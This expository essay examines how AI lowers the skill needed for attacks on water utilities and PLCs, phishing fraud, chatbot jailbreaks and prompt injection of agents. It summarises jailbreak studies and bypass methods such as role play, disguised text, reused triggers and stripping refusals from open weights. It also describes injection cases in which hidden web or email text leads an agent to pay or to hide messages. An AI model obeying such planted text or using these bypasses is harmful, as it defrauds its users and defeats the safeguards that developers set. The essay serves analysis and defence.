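No one knows who the attacker was. Dragos saw no sign of meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, but that doesn't prove the attacker had none. According to the landing page for the company's full report, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, the campaign also compromised 11 government organisations, so the attacker may have known a good deal about ordinary hacking. In the standard's terms, the attacker seems to have had generic skills and borrowed a little industrial skill.

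Dragos warns against making too much of the case. It judges that current models add no new industrial capability, and its investigators have not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own. The models make industrial equipment easier to notice for attackers who are already in the office network, and they speed up everything else. Dragos also concludes that preventive measures alone are becoming insufficient and that operators need monitoring, which Dragos sells. The Monterrey case fits that conclusion poorly, because preventive measures worked there.

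### Known methods, less expertise

US officials sounded more worried by August 2026. The National Security Agency and four other bodies reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) that attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens controllers, including two families that Stuxnet had targeted. The scripts combine published information about known weaknesses with a free programming library, and are disguised as ordinary monitoring tools. The agencies wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to make such scripts work. They judged that the attackers were mostly exploring and practising to prepare for later disruption.

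This is compatible with Dragos's view that AI has added nothing new, because a technique can be old and still be too hard for most people who want to use it. The agencies' point matters more for the security levels, because IEC 62443 grades attackers by what they can do, not by whether anyone has done it before. An owner who chose SL 2 assumed that people with generic skills could not write to a controller's memory in a form it accepts. If a model can write that script from public documents, the owner should revisit the choice.

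Jones (2026), in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices*, describes a report showing that Claude could help hackers work out attacks on the kind of controllers water utilities use.

The damage so far has been limited. Also in August, attackers changed the water pressure in some American towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution. Sabin reports that one of the AI-written scripts targeted a type of device that played a key part in these attacks. Sabin also cites a British newspaper's account of a four-day shutdown at a UK power plant around the same time. In *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, Jones (2026) names Iran-linked groups as the suspects. Such groups have studied American infrastructure for years, so the August attacks are evidence that AI saves time for people who already know the field, but they provide little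 evidence about whether a novice could have done the same.

### Should the levels follow consequences?

River Caudle argued in November 2025 that security levels should be based on the consequences of an attack, not on the attacker. A burst water main floods the same streets whether the attacker was skilled or not. The consequences also change slowly, because they depend on pipes, pressures and the number of people living downstream, while the skill available to an attacker can change whenever a company releases a new AI model.

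PERA sets out a scale based on consequences and reports that many corporations use one. Level 1 is a nuisance alarm that someone has to investigate. At level 2, production slows or quality suffers. At level 3, production stops or equipment is damaged. At level 4, people may die or major equipment may be destroyed. PERA objects to grading by attacker because managers can compare the cost of a week's lost production with the cost of preventing it, but they can't easily compare "moderate motivation" with the risk of a fire.

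Defenders of IEC 62443 can reply that the standard already accounts for consequences. Its security levels describe attackers, but owners choose a level for each zone after a risk assessment that considers what an attack could do. ISAGCA's *Cybersecurity Risk Assessment According to ISA/IEC 62443-3-2*, from an industry alliance that promotes the standard, stresses that an attack can have serious safety and environmental effects as well as financial ones. Cisco's *What is IEC62443* describes an analysis of criticality, likelihood and impact, including injury, death and pollution. A guide from VDMA, the German engineering industry's association, has users assign impact levels and then work out how much risk remains after protective measures. On this view, a chlorine store gets a high target because a leak could kill people, and engineers use the description of the attacker only to decide how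 strong to make the defences.

The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the attacker's skill still affects the estimate of likelihood. Suppose an attack on a pumping station would cause $20 million of damage, and the owner puts the chance at one in a thousand a year because so few people understand the equipment. The expected loss is $20,000 a year, and spending $100,000 a year on protection looks wasteful. If AI raises the chance to one in fifty, the expected loss becomes $400,000 a year and the same protection is worth buying. These figures are invented, but real assessments have the same structure. They rely on likelihoods for which nobody has good data, and owners may go years without redoing them.

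The Aliquippa attack supports Caudle's argument. An assessor asking who would want to attack a small town's booster station would probably not have thought of the Revolutionary Guards, who were interested in the brand of the controller. Asking what would happen if the pressure failed would have been useful without having to guess that Iran might attack. The Monterrey attack also supports the argument, because the attacker wanted government data and became interested in the water system only after an AI model identified it. The standard treats motivation as a property of the attacker, but in Monterrey it changed during the attack.

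Knowing the consequences of an attack is less useful for choosing the defence. To prevent the sewage spill at Maroochy, people there would have had to consider a former contractor with a radio, and then make the pumping stations check where commands came from. Likewise, engineers at the enrichment plant would not have learned from a high consequence rating that they should worry about USB sticks. Designers need some picture of the attacker, even if they stop using it to decide how much protection a zone deserves.

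Many of the recent victims would have been just as exposed under either scheme. At SL 1, the level meant for accidents, IEC 62443 already calls for user logins and changeable default passwords. A controller on the open internet with no password doesn't meet even that level. Small water utilities often lack the money and staff to do better, and in the United States no one requires them to. Sabin reports that the Environmental Protection Agency tried to require basic security measures under President Biden, then withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court.

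Thinking about consequences does lead to some protections that work against attackers of any skill. A mechanical relief valve opens at a set pressure whatever the controller's program makes the pumps do. In its advisory on the Iranian campaign, CISA recommends turning the physical switch on the front of one manufacturer's controllers to "run". Nobody can then replace the control program over the network until someone turns the switch back by hand, although an intruder may still be able to change settings through the operator's screen.

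## Fraud and phishing, where the target is a person

Anyone who can lie can attempt fraud without technical knowledge, because people take instructions in ordinary language. A phishing message appears to come from a bank, a colleague or a delivery firm, and asks the reader to click a link, type a password or send money. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person.

Fraud was limited by other shortages. It takes labour, because someone has to answer the questions that victims usually ask before sending their savings abroad. It takes fluent language, which a gang targeting another country may not have. The most convincing frauds also take knowledge of the victim, such as her lawyer's name and the date she is due to pay for her house. Language models can now supply much of this cheaply.

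### Why scammers mention Nigeria

In a familiar scam email, a stranger in West Africa offers a share of a fortune to anyone who will help move it, and later asks for fees. In one online collection of these emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argues that naming Nigeria makes business sense even though many people associate the country with this fraud.

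Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to answer each reply by hand. If someone writes back for two weeks and then backs out, that work is wasted. An absurd letter deters most people who would later back out, so the few who reply are much more likely to pay.

Suppose a conversation that leads nowhere costs the scammer *C*, a victim who pays brings a net gain of *G*, and a share *d* of the people who reply will eventually pay. Answering every reply is profitable only if

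*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If each conversation costs $20 and each victim sends $2,000, the net gain is $1,980 and the threshold is 20/2,000, or 1%. The following invented figures compare two letters, each sent to a million people.

| Letter | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $0.10 a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 50 | –$100,000 | $99,000 |
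| Absurd | 500 | 30 | $50,000 | $59,950 |

If each conversation costs the scammer $20, the plausible letter loses money because only 0.5% of the people who reply will pay. With the absurd letter, the scammer misses 20 of the 50 victims but has 9,500 fewer conversations, and 6% of the people who reply will pay.

Herley had no accounts from real scammers, and his argument doesn't require them to have worked any of this out. They may have just copied the letters that earned money.

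### When conversations cost almost nothing

If a chatbot can hold each conversation for ten cents, the threshold falls from one payer in 100 replies to one in 20,000. With these figures, the plausible letter earns more than the absurd one once a conversation costs less than about $4.20. The 20 additional victims are people the absurd letter would have put off, and a ridiculous story becomes a less useful warning sign.

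Cheap conversations also help beginners, who may otherwise run out of money before they find a victim. Herley gives the example of a scammer with $10,000 who spends $20 on each target and has a one in 1,000 chance of success with each. The scammer has a 60% chance of going broke before the first success. At ten cents a target, $10,000 pays for 100,000 attempts, enough to find about 100 victims.

Scam-baiting, in which people pose as victims to waste scammers' time, also becomes a weaker defence. Herley suggested that defenders could do this deliberately to make fraud unprofitable, but when a chatbot handles the conversation, the wasted time costs its operator only a few cents.

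The scammer still has to collect the money. Suppose the gang in the example can move only 30 payments, perhaps because it is short of money mules, like the password thieves. If each conversation costs ten cents, the plausible letter then earns $59,000, slightly less than the absurd one, because the gang can't collect from the extra victims.

### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Early experiments tested whether a model could write a persuasive email. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) compared emails by OpenAI's GPT-4 with emails that people had designed using psychological techniques. Up to 44% of recipients clicked on GPT-4's emails and up to 79% on the human ones, according to a summary in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026).

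Some of the same researchers then also automated the research on each victim. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report a test, first released in 2024, on 101 people recruited around universities. The participants had agreed to receive targeted marketing emails and had stated their affiliation and field. An AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote an email based on what it found. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a person helped the AI and 12% for ordinary scam emails.

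Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on the 54% is roughly 20 percentage points either way. The study can show that tailored emails did much better than ordinary scams, but not that AI had caught up with experts. The researchers also estimate that automation makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable, based on an economic model rather than observed crimes.

Czybik and colleagues ran a far larger test on 7,741 employees of a German university. Starting from email addresses alone, they found public information about 4,010 of the employees. Freely available models running on the researchers' own hardware turned that information into profiles and wrote 3,310 tailored emails. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 tailored emails, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. Everyone else received a generic message.

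About 10% of recipients clicked on the tailored emails written by AI, and 24.2% clicked on those written by the researcher. For generic emails, the rates were 3.7% when AI wrote them and 4.1% when a person did. Knowledge of the recipient therefore raised click rates, while fluent AI prose gave no advantage by itself, at least with the one generic email tested.

In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI personalisation less than doubled the click rate on phishing emails among people with public profiles. The paper says the rate almost tripled, but most people who received generic emails had no public profile, and people with profiles clicked more often on generic emails too, about 6% of the time on average. Personalisation also barely helped with the employees who had the most information online, apparently because the models paraphrased the details so heavily that little specific to the person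 remained.

The AI's advantage was its low cost, about three cents per email or roughly 30 cents per click. The researcher spent seven minutes on each email, or nearly half an hour per click. At three cents an email, an attacker can afford to tailor one to every employee, including those who were never worth a researcher's time.

Staff knew that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably reduced the number of clicks. The models were also weaker than the best commercial ones at the time. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through. This may have mattered little, because the filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when the researchers tested it. A language model may do better as a filter. In a separate test by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97.25% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 messages, with no false alarms.

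*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to judge emails instead of tracking whether they clicked. On average, they rated the AI-written emails 4.17 for realism and the comparison emails 3.77. None of these experiments measured stolen money.

### Reported losses

Official figures measure the money lost, but only when victims report it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, about 4% of the total. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell that a message or voice came from a machine. The FBI did not publish a comparable AI figure for earlier years, so its data don't show whether these losses are rising.

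Phishing complaints fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, though they should have risen if AI had simply made phishing more common. Over the same period, reported losses grew from $19 million to $216 million, raising the average loss per complaint from about $63 to over $1,100. Better targeting could explain the higher average, but so could a change in which victims complain.

Fluent, well-researched emails ought to be especially useful for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment. Losses from this fraud were $2.9 billion in 2023, $2.8 billion in 2024 and $3.0 billion in 2025. Over the same period, losses to investment scams nearly doubled to $8.6 billion. Most of that came from fake cryptocurrency investments, in which scammers talk to victims for a long time and collect payments that banks find hard to reverse.

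According to the FBI, criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of these cryptocurrency scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. This gave them cheap labour for conversations with their targets before chatbots could do the work. The report describes scammers using AI to generate thousands of different conversations quickly, but its figures can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of forced labour and cryptocurrency.

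### Training people to spot lies

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. Over eight months, the employees received one fake email a month, drawn from a set of ten. The researchers randomly divided them into five groups. Four saw different kinds of lesson after clicking, and the fifth saw only an error page.

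Employees in the groups with lessons clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those without. The study was large enough for the researchers to be confident that the effect was real, but it was much smaller than the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

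More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter. Those who finished an interactive lesson were less likely to click on phishing links later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual course had no detectable effect, since employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it a year before.

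A small improvement matters even less when the attacker needs only one success. If an attacker emails 50 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one clicks is 99.5%. If training cuts each employee's chance to 8.3%, the chance that at least one clicks falls to 98.7%.

Czybik and colleagues still recommend teaching people about personalised emails. They note that clicks on generic phishing at their university were lower than in the previous year's exercises, though holidays and unused accounts may explain some of the drop. In *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, presented at the Black Hat security conference, San Diego team members Dameff and Mirian (2025) advised organisations to look for better uses of their time than training.

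### Procedures that work after someone is fooled

Czybik and colleagues put technical limits first among their recommendations, because some people will always click. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, advises organisations to assume that attackers will eventually take over some accounts. A stolen password should not be enough to log in, and an account should give access only to what its owner needs for work.

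Phishing-resistant login methods, such as passkeys, protect users against fake websites. With an ordinary one-time code, a victim can type her password and the code into a fake site, whose operator passes them to the real one within seconds. With a passkey, the user's device creates a secret key tied to the real website's address when she registers. At each login, the site sends a random number and the device signs it with the key. A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key for it and produces no usable signature, even if the site fools the user. The secret key never appears on the screen, so she can't read it out to a caller either.

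Passkeys don't help if a scammer persuades someone to log in to the real bank and send the money herself. Organisations use call-backs to guard against this. When a supplier emails new bank details, the clerk calls the supplier on a number already on file, never one given in the email. A cloned voice on an incoming call doesn't defeat this check, because the clerk makes a new call to the real supplier. Payment limits also help. If a clerk needs a colleague's approval to send more than $10,000, a scammer who fools only the clerk can't get more than that in a single payment.

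Checks between banks can save a payment after the sender has been fooled. In March 2025, an elderly house buyer in Missouri received an email with false instructions to wire over $1.3 million. After a complaint, the FBI got banks to freeze the receiving account, whose owner was also a scam victim and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. The next month, staff at a city government office in Oregon were fooled into wiring more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank asked the sending bank to confirm the instructions. They turned out to be fraudulent, and the sending bank recalled the money.

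Calling back to confirm a payment request delays honest payments, and staff under pressure may skip the call. A passkey is only as secure as the process for replacing a lost one, and a caller may be able to deceive the helpdesk employee who handles replacements. Private individuals usually have no colleague to approve a payment, and an investment scammer can spend weeks persuading a victim to ignore the bank's warnings.

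### People and language models as targets

Anyone can try to persuade a language model, as they can a person, and training either one lowers the risk of a bad response without removing it. An AI agent's permissions should therefore not depend on what it reads, just as an email should not be enough to release a payment.

People and AI models differ in how widely one successful lie can be reused. The vacation email fooled 31% of its recipients in San Diego, and an attacker could not have known in advance which ones. Copies of one model are much more alike than people are, so if thousands of companies used the same model to approve invoices, wording that fooled one copy would probably fool many of the others. An attacker could also practise on a copy of the model first, which is hardly possible with a particular accounts clerk.

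Herley's model illustrates how much variety among potential victims can protect them. In one of his examples, a scammer can profitably target 34% of the people who would fall for a certain scam. If the same people are divided among 20 different scams, each of which works only on its own group, the share drops to 2% because the scammer wastes so much effort on the wrong people. This protection depends on failed attempts being expensive, so it weakens for people as well when AI can hold the conversations cheaply.

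Uniformity also helps defenders, because a developer who finds a weakness can update every copy of the model at once. The hospital had to reach its employees one by one, and most of them closed the page.

People also remember earlier attempts, so a clerk who refused a strange request on Monday will be wary of a similar one on Tuesday and may warn her colleagues. Memory doesn't always protect them, since about a quarter of the San Diego employees clicked on at least two fake emails. But an attacker who fails with a chatbot can often start a new conversation in which it has no record of the first attempt, unless the developer is monitoring for repeated tries.

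Employers can also hold people to account. Ho and colleagues cite a study by Lain and colleagues in which emails warning staff of consequences for failing future phishing tests worked as well as training. But fear of consequences can also help a swindler, because an employee may not dare to question an urgent order that seems to come from the chief executive. A model can't be disciplined like an employee, so any penalty for its mistakes has to fall on the companies that build or deploy it.

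## Chatbots that ordinary users try to talk out of their rules

Anyone who can type can attempt a jailbreak, but whether it works depends a lot on the chatbot. In July 2026, researchers got past the safeguards of two leading models by randomly combining published tricks, but none of the combinations worked on two other models. Skill matters less once somebody has succeeded, because a jailbreak is usually text that other users can copy.

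### Why learned rules have gaps

A developer can't list every way someone might ask for help with poison gas, so it collects example requests, marks the ones the model should refuse, and trains the model until it mostly refuses those and answers the rest. The developer hopes the model will also refuse harmful requests that are not among the examples. The model usually does, but nobody can test every wording.

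*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that traces jailbreaks to two causes. One is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to do what users ask but also to refuse some requests, and a request can bring these aims into conflict. For example, a shop might train its chatbot to answer customers' questions fully and never to recommend a rival's products. If a customer asks which of two vacuum cleaners is better, and the better one is the rival's, the chatbot can't do both.

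The other cause is "mismatched generalization". A model learns language from a much wider range of text than its safety training covers, so it may understand a request in a style or language for which it has seen few examples of refusal.

A user can find either kind of gap by accident. An attack on conventional software often fails because of one misplaced character, but a chatbot will respond to almost any wording. If it refuses, it often explains why, which helps the user decide what to change.

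### Novices, experts and a fake news story

In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared novices and experts. They recruited 92 people, all of whom had used ChatGPT, and asked them to rate their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 5 or less counted as novices and the other 46 as experts. Everyone had to get OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story. They could try as often as they liked, and half of each group could ask ChatGPT for help with the wording.

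The researchers scored each answer by how much detail it gave and recorded each person's best score. Experts reached the high scores of 2 and 3 more often, while some novices finished with 0 because every attempt had failed. But novices often succeeded too. Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference.

Most novices (39 of 46) and 11 of the experts asked for the story outright, and all these requests failed. Making only minor changes to the request, which 21 novices tried, also failed. Novices did better when they invented a pretext, and their pretexts were more varied than those of the experts, who mostly imitated jailbreaks they had seen online. The experts' advantage therefore seems to have come largely from knowing what had worked for other people, which a novice could learn in an afternoon.

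GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and asking for a fake news story is mild compared with asking for help making a nerve agent. The participants also rated their own expertise. The study is still useful as a record of how little practice people needed to get past early safeguards.

In a 2025 challenge, Giarrusso and colleagues recorded which approaches worked when 48 master's students on an AI course attacked Minerva, a small Italian language model. Each student had two hours. There were nine kinds of task, from getting the model to make biased statements to getting it to reveal a hidden word. Of 1,364 conversations, 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The table gives the success rate per conversation for some of the approaches. A conversation that combined several approaches counts under each.

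| Approach | Conversations | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reusing trigger text that others had found by computer search | 51 | 12 | 23.5% |
| Steering the conversation with false or escalating material | 198 | 34 | 17.2% |
| Role play and fictional settings | 696 | 105 | 15.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 | 36 | 14.4% |
| Disguising the text | 139 | 13 | 9.4% |
| No technique, just asking | 110 | 7 | 6.4% |

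Simply asking worked about one time in sixteen. Disguising the text worked slightly more often, but with so few successes the difference could easily be due to chance. The students chose their own approaches and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the table can't show which approach is best. These students also knew more about AI than most people, and Minerva is much weaker than the models behind commercial chatbots.

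Two other teams used software to imitate a non-expert. *Speak Easy* (Chan, Ri and colleagues, 2025) simulated ordinary conversations and raised the average success rate of harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o from 9.2% to 55.5%, although the program also used specially trained models to pick the most useful answers. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (Shukla, Ritik and colleagues, 2026) simulated someone who learns by trial and error which of 70 known jailbreaks to use, and reached average success rates of up to 97% across 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

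Novices often don't need a jailbreak. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which novices used AI models from mid-2025 to answer biology questions, some relevant to weapons. In their written responses, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards. That figure includes people whose questions the models simply answered, so it doesn't show that nine in ten could have overcome a firm refusal.

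### Fourteen thousand people against one filter

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defence that adds two filters to the model, one to check what the user sends and one to check the model's answer. Anthropic wrote a list, which it calls a constitution, of what to allow (such as recipes for mustard) and what to block (such as recipes for mustard gas). Claude then generated many sample requests and answers for each category, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks, and Anthropic trained the filters on them. The filters still learn from examples, so they can have gaps too, but an attacker has to find wording that gets past the model and both filters.

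Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to jailbreak an early prototype, for a reward of up to $15,000. None found a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the computing power needed by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. If the increase is real, a service with ten million conversations a day would refuse an additional 38,000. A developer therefore can't keep making its filters stricter without refusing many legitimate questions, such as those from chemistry students.

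From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack this version. Participants had to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons in detail, and an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough. Partway through, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak.

In more than 800,000 chats, 13,960 people tried to talk the chatbot out of its rules. Of these, 339 (2.4%) passed at least one level. Four participants, about one in 3,500, passed all eight, none before the sixth day. One of the four, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. Another winner's method was a borderline case of a universal jailbreak, because it involved feeding the model parts of one answer and making substantial changes for some other questions.

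The winners probably differed from everyone else in time spent as well as skill. Participants spent an estimated 10,000 hours or more on the challenge in total. The 339 who passed at least one level spent about 3,700 of those hours, or 11 hours each, while the rest averaged roughly half an hour. Anthropic didn't report participants' backgrounds, so we can't tell how a patient novice would have done. But the results suggest that a casual user who tries for half an hour has very little chance against a system like this.

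### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures safeguards by how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the specialists needed ten minutes to break the first model's safeguards and more than seven hours to break the second's. The institute expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack on the second model, but gives no figure.

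Its researchers had by then found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. One of them, Davies (2025), calls time a rough measure in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, because it depends on who is attacking and what they already know. He also expects attacks to become more sophisticated as defences improve.

The time needed to break safeguards varied greatly by topic. Davies's team took about five hours to break one model's safeguards on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful topics. Developers put most of their effort into a few dangers, and some have policies that require stronger safeguards for them. A chatbot may therefore be well guarded against questions about viruses but not against requests for abuse or fraud.

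The time needed to jailbreak a model also varied between companies, from about 30 minutes to five hours. Smarter models were not much harder to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the improvement to companies' targeted work on safeguards.

In 2026, experts could still bypass a model's safeguards with hours of work. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request that OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent over several steps.

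### Weakly and strongly guarded systems

A July 2026 test in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to measuring how much an attacker's skill helps. The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. A computer generated 1,000 random combinations of these techniques, and an experienced tester chose another 500. The researchers tried the combinations on requests in five fields: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one field.

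| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Against Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's, so the expert's choices were about 12 times as likely to work. Against Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%, a ratio of about 26. Expertise saved a lot of effort, but an attacker without it could spend a few hundred dollars on computing instead. Against Claude and GPT, the expert found no more than the random search did.

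The random search is an imperfect stand-in for a novice, because specialists had collected the techniques, rewritten them and built the software that tried them. Someone starting from nothing would have to do that work or find somebody else's toolkit, as script kiddies did.

Finding no universal jailbreak also doesn't mean that a system is secure. Timm and colleagues tested only fixed attacks, not ones that adapt to the target's replies. They found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, though the institute's specialists had found one in six hours. OpenAI had updated its safeguards after the institute reported its attack, which may explain some of the difference, but the specialists were also free to invent new attacks.

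An attacker may need little more than published techniques and patience to break a weakly guarded system, but a strongly guarded one requires a new attack, which has so far taken specialists hours to invent. The same system can be strong on one topic and weak on another. Timm and colleagues found that the expert's universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten on Grok 4.3 to none on the later Grok 4.5, while the numbers in the other four fields were similar or higher.

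### One success, many users

The institute's specialists broke the first of the two models in ten minutes because they used a public attack that someone else had developed. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe, because a user can apply it repeatedly to get different pieces of harmful information. That matters for a project such as making a weapon, which requires answers to many questions.

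Sharing a jailbreak is easier than sharing the attack programs described earlier, since the recipient usually has nothing to install. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreaks from websites, forums and chat groups. Some of these sources let users vote on how well each jailbreak worked, so a novice could start with the highest-rated ones. The students in the Italian challenge had their highest success rate when they reused triggers that other researchers had discovered.

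When an expert spends seven hours on a universal jailbreak and 1,000 people then use it, the expert's work comes to about 25 seconds per user. If the winning team in Anthropic's challenge had posted its universal jailbreak while the contest was running, thousands of people who had failed could probably have passed all eight levels by copying it. The hours it takes to find a jailbreak are therefore a poor guide to how many people will use it, which depends more on how widely it spreads and how long it keeps working.

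### What limits reuse

Companies can patch a jailbreak once they know about it. They also block prompts that circulate widely, so Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of the techniques they collected to work less well and rewrote most of them. Posting a jailbreak publicly lets more people use it but also brings it to the company's attention, so it may last longer if it stays within a small group.

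Blocking one jailbreak prompt doesn't necessarily fix the weakness it exploits, and someone who understands why the prompt worked can reword it. It can also be hard to tell whether a patch works. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards, the institute could not check the final version because of a configuration problem.

Patching an open-weight model does not fix copies that people have already downloaded. The "weights" are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters. The UK AI Security Institute says that basic techniques can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals. A person who does this no longer needs a jailbreak and can give the altered model to people who know nothing about how it was done.

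A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for suspicious accounts and suspend them. This hinders people searching for a jailbreak more than those who copy one. The 339 people who passed a level in Anthropic's challenge averaged nearly 900 chats each. On its ordinary service, Anthropic could investigate people who repeatedly set off its filters and update the filters if it found a weakness. It did neither during the challenge, which made the participants' task easier. Someone who pastes in a finished jailbreak may never set off a filter, so the company may not notice until it learns of the jailbreak some other way. A suspended user can also try to open another account or move to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

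A jailbreak can also make a model less capable, for instance because the model has to decode a disguised question before answering it. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* that this loss shrinks as models improve, which makes it a less useful safeguard than it once seemed. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using questions on scientific knowledge and reasoning. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it could reason at length. The losses were greater on questions that required more reasoning, and a preliminary test on a task for AI agents found an average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss when they argue that a model is safe to release.

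Even if the model answers as well as it can, a novice may not be able to tell whether the answer is right. Anyone can judge whether a fake news story is believable, so a successful jailbreak gives the user something to post immediately. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are harder to check. In Anthropic's challenge, a grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and participants learned whether theirs had enough detail. Someone planning a real attack would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they work, which takes materials, time and laboratory skill, and could poison the attacker.

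## AI agents that can be misled by text anyone can write

A prompt injection, unlike a jailbreak, usually comes from someone other than the model's user. Anyone who can post a review or send an email can attempt one. Public competitions have recorded tens of thousands of successful attempts, but in one competition about fifty people made nearly nine in ten of them.

### An order for lemon tarts

Suppose Maya asks her AI agent, which has access to her email and payment card, to book a table near her office. The agent opens several restaurants' websites. At the bottom of one page, in pale grey type that few customers would notice, the owner has written that AI assistants making a booking should also order a dozen lemon tarts.

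Maya's agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests to use tools. The program puts Maya's request and the text of the web page into one document and passes it to the model, which predicts what should come next. The sentence about tarts looks much like the instructions the model learned to follow in training. If the model treats that sentence as an instruction, it produces a request to place the order. Nothing in this request shows that it originated with the restaurant, so the program pays with Maya's card.

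The owner needed only a place to leave text and an agent that would read it and could make payments. He had never heard of Maya and didn't need her password or access to her computer. If she had not connected her card, the same sentence could have done little more than add an odd remark to the agent's reply.

Strangers can leave text in many places, including product reviews, CVs, calendar entries, adverts and code comments. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent checks someone's inbox for urgent messages. A fake marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the user sees a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

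### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

A similar attack, SQL injection, was for years one of the most common ways to break into websites. SQL is a language for sending commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website finds orders by pasting whatever surname a visitor types into a ready-made SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead can turn the search into a different command, such as one that lists every customer.

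Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The website sends the database a command with a blank for the customer's surname, and sends the surname separately. The database parses the command before filling in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor types as a surname. If the visitor types SQL code, the database searches for a customer with that code as a surname and finds none.

Parameterised queries cured SQL injection by keeping instructions separate from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that current language models have no such separation. Developers can label untrusted text or train the model to give it less weight, but the model still processes the labels and the text together. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody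 will ever find a similar cure for prompt injection.

His argument implies that no one can guarantee a model will resist every attack, at least as models are built now, but a well-trained model might still resist nearly all of them.

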